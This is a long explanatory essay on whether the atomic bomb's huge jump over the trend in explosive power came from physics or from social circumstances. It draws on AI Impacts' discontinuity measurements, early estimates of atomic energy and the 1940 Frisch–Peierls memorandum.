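# Physics or society: what causes the largest jumps in technological history, and can trends predict them?

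## The question, and how a technological jump is measured

Most technologies improve in small steps, so each new record for speed, strength or low cost is close to the trend set by earlier records. A few records far exceed the trend. The best-known case, and one of the largest, is the atomic bombs of 1945, which were thousands of times more powerful by weight than any earlier explosive. The causes of such jumps are disputed, as is whether earlier records could have been used to predict them.

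One side attributes much of a technological jump to people. Korzekwa (2022) wrote *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to judge how abruptly artificial intelligence might advance. He observed that the first version of a new technology is usually close to useless, and that the atomic bomb was the clearest exception he knew. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme behind the bomb, needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, he added that it was a mistake to explain the bomb's suddenness entirely by the physics. A reader disagreed, arguing that the important fact was that physics allows a bomb about a million times more energy-dense than chemical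 explosives, which belongs to "the laws of nature and not the dynamics of human societies".

The reader offered a physical explanation, which traces a jump to physical facts, such as how much energy a kilogram of material holds or the threshold below which a device does not work. A social explanation traces the jump to spending, war, demand, institutions or the decisions of individuals. Few people hold purely one view or the other, and Korzekwa objected only to the word "entirely".

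### Measuring a jump

Identifying a technological jump requires a metric, which is a quantity whose record value can be tracked over time, such as the span of the longest bridge or the explosive energy in a kilogram of bomb. The earlier records on that metric form the trend, and trend extrapolation forecasts the metric by continuing the curve that fits them. A discontinuity is a new record far above that curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size by how many years ahead of the trend the record came.

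An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the best water pump in the world lifts 100 litres a minute, and that this record has doubled every 50 years. An engineer then unveils a pump that lifts 800. Eightfold is three doublings, and three doublings at the old pace would have taken 150 years, so the jump is worth 150 years. If some time has passed since the old record, it comes off the total:

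size in years = doubling time × log₂(new record ÷ old record) − years since the old record

If the two pumps are ten years apart, the discontinuity shrinks to 140 years. If they are 150 years apart, there is none, because the trend would have put the record at 800 litres by then. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explicitly does not count a hundred years of stagnation followed by a hundred years' worth of progress in one step.

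The result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. Had the pump record doubled every five years, the same eightfold gain would equal only 15 years of progress. A huge figure can therefore reflect slow earlier progress as much as a remarkable invention. Explosives had improved slowly, with Korzekwa putting their gain in energy per kilogram at about 20 per cent over the century before 1945. The assumed shape of the curve also matters. If the pump record rose from 50 to 100 litres in the last 50 years, one could also read that as a steady gain of one litre a year, and the new pump would then be 700 years early instead of 150.

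AI Impacts assumes a trend is linear or exponential unless the data clearly have some other shape, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It classes a discontinuity of 100 years or more as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new record lies clearly outside any plausible reading of the earlier trend. This judgement is subjective and hard to make with confidence when the early records are few or irregular.

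A discontinuity is, by definition, a jump that extrapolating the past trend in a given metric fails to predict. A forecaster might still have predicted the event by following a different metric, or by using physical measurements of atoms instead of trends.

If the new pump costs eight times as much as the old one, it is still 150 years ahead of its time in litres per minute, but it is no better in litres per minute per dollar. Nuclear weapons look similar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about seven thousand years on the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. It finds no clear improvement in cost per ton of TNT equivalent, but AI Impacts acknowledges that this evidence is weak because it found too few early prices to establish a trend.

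Message length, like cost, can determine whether a jump appears. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week to cross. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted this as a very large jump in the speed of sending 140 characters. But a ship would still have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words, so anyone tracking messages that long would have recorded no progress.

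The best metric to use depends on what one wants to know. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, listed several, each closer than the last to what a government at war cares about: energy per dollar, destruction per dollar, and the effect on the chance of winning. She guessed that progress becomes smoother as the metric approaches people's real aims, because they will already have looked for every small improvement. But she noted that the atomic bomb might be an exception. One aeroplane could deliver an explosion that would otherwise have taken many, and aircraft and crews appear to have cost much more than the bombs they carried, so the cost of delivering an explosion may well have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

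### Size, timing and effect

Arguments about the bomb often confuse three questions: how large the jump was, why it came when it did, and what it changed in the world. Measuring the jump in years adds to the confusion, because the figure can be mistaken for a claim about dates. A jump of seven thousand years means that the bomb advanced explosive power by as much as seven thousand years of progress at the earlier pace of chemical explosives. It doesn't mean that the world would have waited until the ninetieth century for the bomb without the Manhattan Project, or that chemical explosives would ever have reached the same power.

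The size of a jump and its timing can have different causes. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) attributed the size of the nuclear jump to physics, and treated it as a coincidence that the discovery behind the bomb came just before the largest war in history. The war then helps explain the haste and expense of the bomb's development. She called these guesses speculative, but they show how a physical explanation of the size can be combined with a largely social explanation of the timing. Similarly, Grace suggested that Cyrus Field, a promoter who raised money for repeated attempts to lay the Atlantic telegraph cable, may have brought it forward by years. He could hardly have changed how much faster an electric signal was than a ship.

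Korzekwa's comparison of the laser with the atomic bomb suggests that society can affect the size of a technological jump as well as its timing. By his account, the laser's basic physical advantage over other light sources is at least as great as that of nuclear over conventional explosives, yet the first laser was not very useful. Experiments with lasers were cheap, so nobody had to get the first one right. The bomb's builders had about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium in a single weapon and a strong incentive to avoid trial and error. If he is right, physics determined how much energy was available, but circumstances affected how much of it the first device exploited.

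A technology's effect on society is a separate question with its own literature. Karl Marx remarked that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994) collects thirteen essays on how far a society's technology determines its political and economic forms. New weapons may have less effect than one expects. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, reproduces a passage according to which no new weapon had by itself altered the conduct of war or the balance of power until armies built it into a new system of tactics. The passage excepts only strategic nuclear weapons, and adds that the changes they caused had yet to be tested in war.

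The reader who replied to Korzekwa claimed that the energy density of the bomb determined the strategic landscape after the Second World War. Inferring the effect of a jump from its size needs a separate argument, because a kilogram of uranium held the same energy for every government, whatever each decided to do about it.

### Chemical energy and nuclear energy

*General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of a US government handbook, defines an explosion as a very rapid release of a large amount of energy in a limited space. This definition covers both TNT and uranium, which differ in the part of the atom their energy comes from.

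Every atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons, surrounded by much lighter electrons that bind atoms together into molecules. When TNT explodes, its carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen atoms rearrange into more tightly bound molecules, which releases energy as heat and pressure. The nuclei don't change. In a nuclear explosion, the protons and neutrons themselves regroup. In fission, the process used in the first atomic bombs, a heavy nucleus such as that of uranium-235 splits into two lighter ones whose particles are more tightly bound. This also releases energy, but far more of it, because the forces inside a nucleus are much stronger than those between atoms. The complete fission of one pound of uranium releases as much energy as about 8,000 tons of TNT, which is about 16 million times as much as the same weight of TNT.

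Grace drew on a published list of energy sources to show how far apart the two kinds lie. A few entries from it are enough:

| Material | Process | Energy (megajoules per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | chemical | 3 |
| TNT | chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | chemical | 44.4 |
| Hydrogen | chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | radioactive decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | fission | 80,620,000 |

Tritium, the poorest nuclear source on her list, holds more than 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel, and nothing on the list falls between them. Chemists could not have closed that gap gradually. High energy per kilogram is also not enough to make an explosive, because the energy has to come out all at once. Petrol, for example, holds nearly ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT in the table.

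For uranium, the chain reaction makes this possible. A single fission is far too small to notice, and a bomb needs more than a million billion billion of them. Each fission begins when a free neutron enters a nucleus, and it releases two or three new neutrons. If two of these split other nuclei, the number of fissions doubles with every round, and about eighty rounds, lasting roughly a millionth of a second in total, are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons escape through the surface, so a lump that is too small cannot sustain the reaction. The smallest amount that can, under given conditions, is the critical mass.

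Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned against confusing two kinds of suddenness in the history of nuclear weapons. One is the quick change of a single pile of uranium from nearly inert to extremely reactive as its operators add material. The other is the jump in the record for explosives between 1940 and 1945. AI Impacts links the jump in the record mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, and not directly to the chain reaction. It is harder to say whether the need for a critical mass also ruled out a weak first bomb.

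### What would count as evidence

The ideal test would be to rerun history with a different war, or none, and see whether the bomb arrived at the same size and date. *Are technologies inevitable*, by the innovation researcher Matt Clancy, considers this kind of rerun. It first makes a case for strong path dependence, the view that small early differences lead to quite different technologies. Technologies are largely combinations of earlier ones, and the number of possible combinations is vast. Clancy then qualifies the argument, partly on the grounds that inventors can probably reach the small set of universal regularities in nature by many paths. Fission would be such a regularity, but the Manhattan Project would not.

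Since nobody can rerun history, researchers look for cases where it has repeated itself. The essay *Progression of the Inevitable* names three signs that the path of technology is inevitable: trends that hold steady despite attempts to shift them, technologies that developed in the same order on separate continents, and inventions that several people made independently. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found large-scale support for independent discovery in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, and concluded that breakthroughs emerge as multiple discoveries rather than singular events.

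This counts against the idea of the lone genius, but it does little to settle whether physics or society matters more. Two scientists may make the same discovery because they are studying the same natural facts, or because they read the same journals and respond to the same demands. Li and colleagues interpret their result as support for the role of historical context. Ancient societies on continents with little or no contact make a better test, because they shared the laws of nature but not much else.

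The atomic bomb is an intermediate case. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that teams in many countries knew in advance how much such a weapon might matter and tried to build one. They faced the same physics with different budgets, governments and fears. If their first weapons were similarly powerful despite those differences, that favours a physical explanation of the jump's size. If teams with more money and a stronger sense of threat finished sooner, that favours a social explanation of its timing. The comparison is imperfect because the teams were not isolated from one another. They had learned from the same published physics, and some of them were at work during the same war.

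The strongest evidence for a social explanation of a jump's size would be a jump that had been feasible for years before anyone wanted to pay for it. The hardest test of a physical explanation is prediction. The reader who disagreed with Korzekwa claimed that physicists could have worked out how powerful nuclear weapons could be from the masses of uranium and its fission products, which they can measure in a laboratory, but not from any record of conventional explosives. If scientists correctly estimated the scale of the energy before any government paid for a weapon, government money cannot have set that scale.

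## 1903–1938: atomic energy foreseen from measurements, not from trends

Scientists estimated the scale of atomic energy four decades before anyone built an atomic bomb. Their evidence came from radioactivity, in which the atoms of certain heavy elements spontaneously break up and emit fast particles. In May 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy published a calculation of the total energy a gram of radium would release as all its atoms broke up.

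A gram of radium would take thousands of years to break up, so they could not directly measure the total energy it would release. They multiplied the energy of one particle by the number of atoms. From the particle's speed and charge, they estimated its energy at about a millionth of a millionth of a joule. If every atom in the gram gave off one particle, the total would be 24 million calories, where one calorie warms a gram of water by one degree. But they knew of five stages in the break-up of radium, each giving off at least one particle, so they took 100 million calories as the lowest safe figure. A radium atom has enough mass for only about 200 such particles, which gave them an upper limit, and they thought the true total might be between one and ten billion calories.

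They then compared this with the most energetic chemical reaction they knew, the burning of hydrogen in oxygen, which releases about 4,000 calories for each gram of water formed. Weight for weight, radioactive change therefore had to release at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. They did not use any record of past fuels or explosives to reach this result. A forecaster in 1903 who extrapolated the pace Korzekwa estimated for explosives would have expected a kilogram of explosive to hold roughly 8 per cent more energy by 1945.

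Radium and uranium behave chemically much like other elements, so Rutherford and Soddy thought that all atoms, not just radioactive ones, probably held large amounts of energy, and that the sun might draw on the same source. But their measurements showed that the energy came out too slowly to use. A gram of radium gave out at least 15,000 calories a year, enough to bring 150 grams of water from freezing to boiling, and uranium gave out about a millionth of that. They did not expect any known physical or chemical influence to change the rate, although they left open the possibility that someone would eventually learn to control it.

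### Soddy's lectures and Wells's novel

Soddy lectured on the subject to a general audience in 1908. *The Interpretation of Radium* (Soddy, 1909), the published version of the lectures, describes a bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about £1. Soddy estimated that it contained as much energy as 900 tons of coal, and that a ton of uranium could light London for a year. By his figures, uranium holds about 2.3 million times as much energy as the same weight of coal. The ratio for complete fission on Grace's list of energy sources is about 3.4 million. Soddy was close, although he worked from slow radioactive decay and knew nothing of fission.

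He also argued that people in his day knew of atomic energy only because it occurred naturally, as early humans had known of fire before they could light one. To release it at will, they would have to turn one element into another, and "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest". He called the fulfilment of the hope "no doubt, far off".

H. G. Wells turned Soddy's lectures into a novel, *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914). He dedicated it to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages came from that book's eleventh chapter, so his idea of the scale of atomic energy is not independent evidence. Wells added a dated history of the future, in which a scientist makes bismuth disintegrate in 1933, the first atomic engine goes into service in 1953, and aeroplanes drop atomic bombs on Paris and Berlin in a world war in 1956.

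Some of these dates are close to those of real events. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and 1953 falls between the first electricity from a reactor, in 1951, and the first nuclear power station to supply a grid, in 1954. But Wells did not claim to have calculated his dates. In a 1921 preface he explained that he had set the war late partly to give the chemist time to make the discovery, and he added that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might be soon enough. He also got the order wrong, giving industry atomic engines before any army had atomic bombs.

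Wells's bomb shows that you can tell little about a future device from the size of the energy store it will use. The bomb contains an invented element that gives out half its remaining energy every 17 days. An airman arms it with his teeth and heaves it over the side of his aircraft, and it burns its way into the ground and erupts like a small volcano for weeks or even years. Wells had imagined radium's decay made much faster, whereas a real bomb releases its energy through a chain reaction that is over almost at once.

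### Calculating the energy from atomic masses

Better evidence came from weighing atoms. Francis Aston, a British chemist and physicist, built an instrument that separated atoms by mass. In 1920 he found that four hydrogen nuclei are heavier than one helium nucleus, though he had mainly been looking for different forms of neon. According to a passage reproduced in physics.info's *Binding Energy*, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington saw the importance at once and argued that year that the sun could shine by turning hydrogen into helium.

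The reasoning rests on Albert Einstein's equation E = mc², in which *c* is the speed of light. If a nucleus weighs less than the parts that formed it, the missing mass has left as energy. Aston later measured small departures from whole-number masses in many elements. He divided each departure by the number of particles in the nucleus and multiplied by 10,000 to get a "packing fraction". Elements of intermediate weight had the lowest values, which means that their particles are the most tightly bound. Joining light nuclei or splitting heavy ones should therefore release energy.

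By modern measurements, an atom of uranium-238 has a mass of 238.0508 units, on a scale where hydrogen is about 1.008. If it splits into two equal halves, each eventually becomes a stable atom of tin-119, with a mass of 118.9033 units.

mass lost = 238.0508 − (2 × 118.9033) = 0.2442 units

fraction of the mass lost = 0.2442 ÷ 238.0508 = 0.001026, or about one gram per kilogram

energy = 0.001026 kg × (300,000,000 metres per second)² = 9.2 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram

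TNT equivalent = 9.2 × 10¹³ ÷ 4.6 × 10⁹ joules per ton = 20,000 tons

The last step uses Grace's value for TNT, and gives a kilogram of uranium the same energy as 20 million kilograms of TNT. The calculation gives 92 million megajoules per kilogram of uranium, while her value is 80.6 million. The idealised split is about 14 per cent too high, partly because real fission also releases neutrons, and partly because neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, carry away some of the energy.

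Physicists had all the inputs for the calculation by the 1930s. Einstein had published his equation relating mass and energy in 1905, and Aston and others had measured a wide range of atomic masses. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with fast protons and found that the energy of the fragments matched the lost mass, within the accuracy of their measurements. The masses of heavy atoms were less certain than they are now, but the estimate did not need to be precise. An error of a tenth of a unit in the mass of uranium would change the calculated energy release by about 40 per cent, while uranium releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than TNT.

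Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch did a similar calculation at the end of 1938, within days of learning that uranium could split. Meitner remembered the formula for nuclear masses, and they found that the two fragments together would be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass. That is close to the 0.24 units above, and the only fact about fission she used was that it happened.

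Without knowing that fact, most physicists before 1938 had no particular reason to ask how much energy two halves of a uranium nucleus would release, because they expected a struck nucleus to lose a small fragment at most. The example uses hindsight to choose that split, but the scale of the energy could be estimated without it, because Rutherford and Soddy had reached a similar scale from radium. On this narrower point, the measurements support the claim in the 2022 LessWrong discussion that atomic masses were a better guide to the power of nuclear weapons than trends in explosives.

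### No known way to release it

For thirty years, scientists spoke of atomic power conditionally. In 1921, Owen Richardson, a London physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that atomic energy would provide an unlimited supply of power if people could intensify and control it (New Zealand Herald, *Energy in the Atom*, 1921). By then Rutherford had turned nitrogen into oxygen by firing particles from radioactive material at it. This showed that transmutation, which Soddy had thought was the key to atomic power, was possible, but it produced no useful power.

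In September 1933 Rutherford reviewed the field for the same association, in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the meeting in *Nature*, records his warning that hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms were "the merest moonshine". News agencies cabled the remark around the world, and the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand printed it two days later in *Splitting the Atom* (1933). He was milder in a broadcast that autumn. The Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported that he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes" and dismissed a popular fear that transmutation might set off an explosion that would destroy the universe.

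Rutherford knew about the energy involved. He had helped make the first estimate of it, and in the Leicester address he treated mass and energy as convertible, but he doubted the means of releasing the energy. A proton that hits a lithium nucleus can free far more energy than it carried, but nuclei are tiny and repel protons because both are positively charged. Nearly all the protons in a beam therefore miss, and accelerating the whole beam takes more energy than the few hits release. "Moonshine" was a fair judgement of the methods physicists were using in 1933, but he was wrong to extend it to atomic power in general.

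In the same address, Rutherford mentioned the neutron, the particle that would prove him wrong. James Chadwick had discovered it in 1932, and the *Nature* report called it a very powerful weapon for future research. Because it has no charge, nuclei do not repel it. Szilard, who had left Germany for London in 1933, read about the speech in a newspaper, and it irritated him. He soon saw that beams might be unnecessary, because an element whose nuclei gave off two neutrons for each one they absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and release energy on its own.

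Szilard applied for patents on the idea in 1934, and in 1936 he assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The patents described how a chain reaction would work, but he did not know which element would sustain one. He suspected beryllium, because according to the published masses it was heavy enough to break up into two helium nuclei and a neutron. Beryllium is in fact stable, and the published mass of helium was wrong. The error would hardly have changed the estimate for uranium, but it was large enough to make beryllium look unstable.

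Physicists could know the energy difference and still fail to recognise fission in the laboratory. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising. Anyone estimating in 1935 when atomic energy would arrive would have had to guess whether a suitable element existed and how long it would take physicists to notice that it was suitable.

### What extrapolation offered instead

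Wells also argued from trends. The narrator of his novel, looking back from a later age, thinks it should have been obvious that war was becoming impossible. Throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the energy people could use had grown, and so had their power to destroy, but their ability to escape had not grown at all. By the eve of the last war, everyone knew that a man could carry enough latent energy in a handbag to wreck half a city.

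The trend's general direction was right, but it can't be used to calculate how strong a weapon would be in any given year. Wells based the handbag on Soddy's bottle of uranium, not on the trend. Without knowing about radium, he could have projected at most larger guns and better chemical explosives from the history of weapons.

The American historian Henry Adams relied more heavily on acceleration. Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* describes his fear that Atlantic civilisation would fall, as he believed Rome had, by using too much energy too quickly. He wrote to his brother of "an ultimate, colossal, cosmic collapse". According to the essay, papers found after his death show a more specific fear of nuclear fission. He cannot have used that term, since he died in 1918, twenty years before anyone discovered fission, but he had seen the excitement over radium. If he feared energy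 from atoms, he may have got the idea from physicists rather than from his curves of acceleration.

"Cosmic collapse" is better read as a striking phrase that later events happened to suit than as a forecast. It is too vague to test, because it specifies no quantity and exhausted coalfields would fulfil it as well as a nuclear war. Adams's later theory comes no closer to predicting the bomb. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, describes how in 1910 Adams applied to civilisation the law that usable energy always dissipates, and took the disorder of modern life as a sign that the decline had begun. That theory gives no obvious reason to expect an enormous new source of energy.

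### Energy that nobody has been able to use

Soddy's lectures are impressive now because uranium became a practical source of energy. A fair test of his method has to count how many of the other large stores of energy that physics permits also became practical.

Antimatter would release the most energy per kilogram. Its particles have the same mass as ordinary ones but the opposite charge, and when the two kinds meet, their entire mass turns into energy. One kilogram, half matter and half antimatter, would release 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, nearly a thousand times as much as uranium. Physicists had found the first such particle, the positive electron, in 1932, and Patrick Blackett spoke about it at the same Leicester session at which Rutherford dismissed atomic power. A listener who ranked the day's discoveries by energy per kilogram would have put positive electrons far ahead of uranium. More than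 ninety years later, antimatter is still not a practical source of energy, because there are no deposits to mine and making it in laboratories takes far more energy than it could give back.

Lead is a closer comparison to uranium than antimatter is, because both metals already exist in the ground. Soddy named lead among the ordinary elements that probably held the same kind of energy. By the calculation above, an atom of lead-208 that splits into two atoms of ruthenium-104 loses about 0.08 per cent of its mass. A kilogram would therefore release as much energy as nearly 16,000 tons of TNT, almost four-fifths of the figure for uranium. Lead is also much cheaper than uranium. Yet there are no lead bombs or lead-fuelled reactors, because splitting a lead nucleus takes a very energetic particle and the neutrons it releases cannot keep a chain reaction going.

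Turning hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy, roughly seven times as much per kilogram as splitting uranium. It was also the first reaction that Aston's mass measurements suggested as an energy source. A forecaster in 1920 would have had good reason to expect hydrogen to come first, but uranium did. Weapon designers later found a way to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

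Soddy knew that a large store of energy could have little practical value, and he gave the tides and the waste heat from steam as examples. He thought uranium was different because its energy would be valuable if anyone could speed up its release. Uranium's energy density could not show whether this was possible. That depended on a detail of how one kind of nucleus responds to a neutron, which no one had observed before 1938, and the date of the discovery depended on who looked for it and when.

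A well-informed physicist in 1935 could still have usefully predicted that if anyone found a way to split uranium in bulk, each kilogram split would release as much energy as thousands of tons of TNT. This prediction gives the size of the jump but not its date or probability. The figure is also an upper limit on the energy per kilogram of uranium in a bomb, since a bomb could blow itself apart before most of its uranium had split. Atomic masses alone could not show how close the first bomb would come to that limit.

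## 1939–1945: why the first nuclear weapons were already so powerful

To estimate the power of a bomb, physicists had to know how much uranium it needed and how much of that would split before the explosion scattered the rest. Otto Frisch, who had calculated the energy of fission with Lise Meitner, and Rudolf Peierls, a Berlin-born theorist, estimated both at the University of Birmingham early in 1940. The British authorities classed them as enemy aliens but let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

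### The memorandum of 1940

Physicists had already discussed a uranium bomb, and their arguments seemed to rule it out. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ in mass. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, so even a large block of natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Several people had tried mixing uranium with water, because slower neutrons are better at splitting the rare isotope, uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, doubted that this would work, and argued that even if it did, it could not make a powerful bomb. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a nucleus. In that time the uranium would heat up, burst its container and spread out, stopping the reaction. The explosion would be about as strong as one from ordinary high explosives.

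Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass the previous autumn but had not put numbers into it. They reasoned that in the pure isotope almost every collision would cause a fission, so the neutrons would not need slowing. A fast neutron would hit a nucleus after travelling about 2.6 centimetres, which would take about 2.6 billionths of a second, so much of the uranium could split before the rest flew apart.

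The formula gave a critical mass of 600 grams, a ball about four centimetres across. Frisch and Peierls suggested that a bomb might explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy the centre of a big city. In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Reed (2025) calls the 1,000-ton estimate very conservative. The two bombs dropped in August 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT.

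But their estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The modern value for a bare sphere is about 46 kilograms. Reed traces the error to their overestimate of the fission cross-section, the effective size of a nucleus as a target for a neutron. This made the calculated distance between collisions too short and the critical sphere too small. The correct sphere is only four times as wide as theirs and somewhat denser, but because mass grows with the cube of the radius, it is nearly eighty times as heavy. James Chadwick noticed that their cross-section was much larger than an American measurement, which they seem not to have known about.

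Reed (2024), in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, nonetheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound. The error affected their estimate of how much uranium a government would need, but not their estimate of the energy released by each kilogram that split. Frisch and Peierls based the energy estimate on about 200 million electron volts per fission, which is still the textbook value.

They also wrote that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that radioactive material carried by the wind would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might find the bomb unsuitable for its own use. If Germany had one, they thought the best reply would be to threaten it with a similar bomb. The memorandum reached the government's scientific advisers, who set up a committee to study the question.

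### Why less uranium does not make a smaller bomb

A gunpowder maker can improve the recipe safely by testing a pinch at a time, because a small amount gives a small explosion. Uranium-235, however, does not explode at all below its critical mass, because too many neutrons escape for the chain reaction to sustain itself. Fissions produce neutrons throughout the volume, and they escape through the surface. A sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons.

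The smallest quantity that can explode is therefore already large. It depends on the conditions, but for a bare sphere it is 46 kilograms. If only one per cent of that split, it would release as much energy as about 8,000 tons of TNT. To release no more energy than 46 kilograms of TNT, the reaction would have to stop after splitting less than three milligrams.

Stopping it that early is difficult because the number of fissions doubles with every round. *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions* gives the number of fissions equivalent to a kiloton of TNT, from which the energy released at each stage follows, starting from a single fission:

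| Rounds completed | Total energy released so far, as TNT |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8 grams |
| 60 | 8 kilograms |
| 70 | 8 tons |
| 80 | 8,300 tons |

The total grows about a thousandfold every ten rounds. The last round releases half the energy, and the last ten release 99.9 per cent. Each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the explosion grows from the size of a large conventional bomb to that of an atomic bomb in about a ten-millionth of a second. The chapter attributes 99.9 per cent of the energy to the last seven rounds, because it uses rounds in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7 instead of doubling.

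The reaction ends when the heated material expands and too many neutrons escape. In the chapter's example, rapid expansion begins only after the reaction has released as much energy as about 100 tons of TNT. That is far more than any single conventional bomb of the Second World War released, and a few more rounds of fission can still occur before the reaction ends.

This example assumes that the mass is well above critical. Just above the critical mass, each round is only slightly larger than the one before, and the material has time to expand while the explosion is still weak. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a bomb with five kilograms of uranium would equal several thousand tons of dynamite, but that one with a single kilogram would be about 500 times weaker. That is still roughly ten tons of dynamite, or about 10,000 times the weight of the uranium, and they considered it formidable.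 They underestimated the mass a bomb would need, but they were right that a nuclear explosion could be much weaker than its full strength.

### Where the seven thousand years come from

AI Impacts measured the jump in the relative effectiveness factor by comparing gunpowder (which it dates to about the year 800), hexanitrobenzene (1942) and Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Hexanitrobenzene was the most powerful explosive for its weight before nuclear weapons, and Fat Man was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT.

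Rounded numbers show how the calculation works. Say that the factor rose from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years:

doubling time = 1,000 years ÷ 2 doublings = 500 years

size of the jump = 4,500 ÷ 2 = 2,250 times, or 11.1 doublings

years of progress = 11.1 × 500 = about 5,600

The published figure is about 7,000 years, and rounding can account for the difference. Hexanitrobenzene's factor is closer to 1.8 than to 2, and it came 1,142 years after gunpowder on these dates. That makes the earlier progress 1.85 doublings, or one every 618 years, and the jump to 4,500 another 11.3 doublings. At the earlier rate, the jump would have taken just under 7,000 years, after subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945. The figure is imprecise because a chemical explosive's factor varies with its use. A factor of 0.55 for gunpowder instead of 0.5 would give about 7,500 years.

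The jump is also enormous under other readings of the trend. AI Impacts puts it at more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if it leaves out gunpowder and fits an exponential to the later explosives. Korzekwa put the improvement over the century before 1945 at about 20 per cent, and at that pace the jump equals about 4,300 years of progress. On a straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the factor rises by only about 0.001 a year, so the jump equals nearly four million years. The choice of curve therefore changes the size of the jump about a thousandfold, but no plausible choice makes it disappear.

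The result also depends little on how much energy the first bomb released for its weight. If Fat Man had released a tenth of the energy for the same weight, the jump would have been about 3.3 doublings smaller and still worth nearly 5,000 years. AI Impacts treats Fat Man as the first nuclear weapon, although the Hiroshima bomb came three days earlier. That bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy as its weight of TNT, and using it instead would reduce the jump by only about 250 years.

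### Different ratios for the same jump

Writers on nuclear weapons compare them with chemical energy using ratios that range from a few thousand to more than ten million. Most of these are compatible, because they compare different things:

| Ratio | Energy per kilogram of this | Divided by energy per kilogram of this |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | the whole Nagasaki bomb | TNT |
| about 100,000 | nuclear sources in general | chemical sources in general |
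| 570,000 | uranium, all of it split | hydrogen |
| 1.8 million | uranium, all of it split | petrol |
| 5 million | the best explosive of 1960 | TNT |
| 16 to 20 million | uranium, all of it split | TNT |

The figure of a hundred thousand is Grace's rough description of the gap between the two groups on her list of energy sources. The LessWrong reader who argued that physics allowed bombs "about a million" times more energy-dense than chemical explosives was also rounding. A million is too low by a factor of more than ten for uranium and TNT, but about right for uranium and petrol. The range in the last row comes from different ways of counting the energy of fission and of TNT. The figure of five million is Grace's for 1960, when designers already had hydrogen bombs.

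Most of the difference between 4,500 and 16 million comes from the weight of material that did not split. Fat Man, which used the artificial element plutonium, weighed about 4.7 tonnes, or 10,300 pounds. According to *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT requires the fission of 2.5 pounds of uranium or plutonium. So about one part in 4,100 of the bomb's weight released nuclear energy, and 16 million divided by 4,100 is about 3,900. The remaining difference from 4,500 comes from rounding and different definitions of the ton.

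AI Impacts notes that this comparison is slightly unfair to nuclear weapons, because it counts the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of conventional ones. Comparing fully split uranium with the conventional explosive hexanitrobenzene would raise the jump from about 7,000 years to about 14,000. The first bomb was crude, and thousands of times less powerful for its weight than its nuclear material could in principle have made it, but it still exceeded the previous record by a factor of about 2,500.

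### The energy gap and the chain reaction

In January 2015, Grace gave two reasons against attributing the jump in the record to the sudden change in uranium at its critical mass. First, she argued that older explosives also depended on chain reactions, so only the source of the energy was new. Second, nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until fission was discovered in 1938, and the first nuclear explosion came less than seven years later. Even if weapons had improved steadily over those years, each year would have seen roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The critical mass could therefore explain only a tiny part of the discontinuity.

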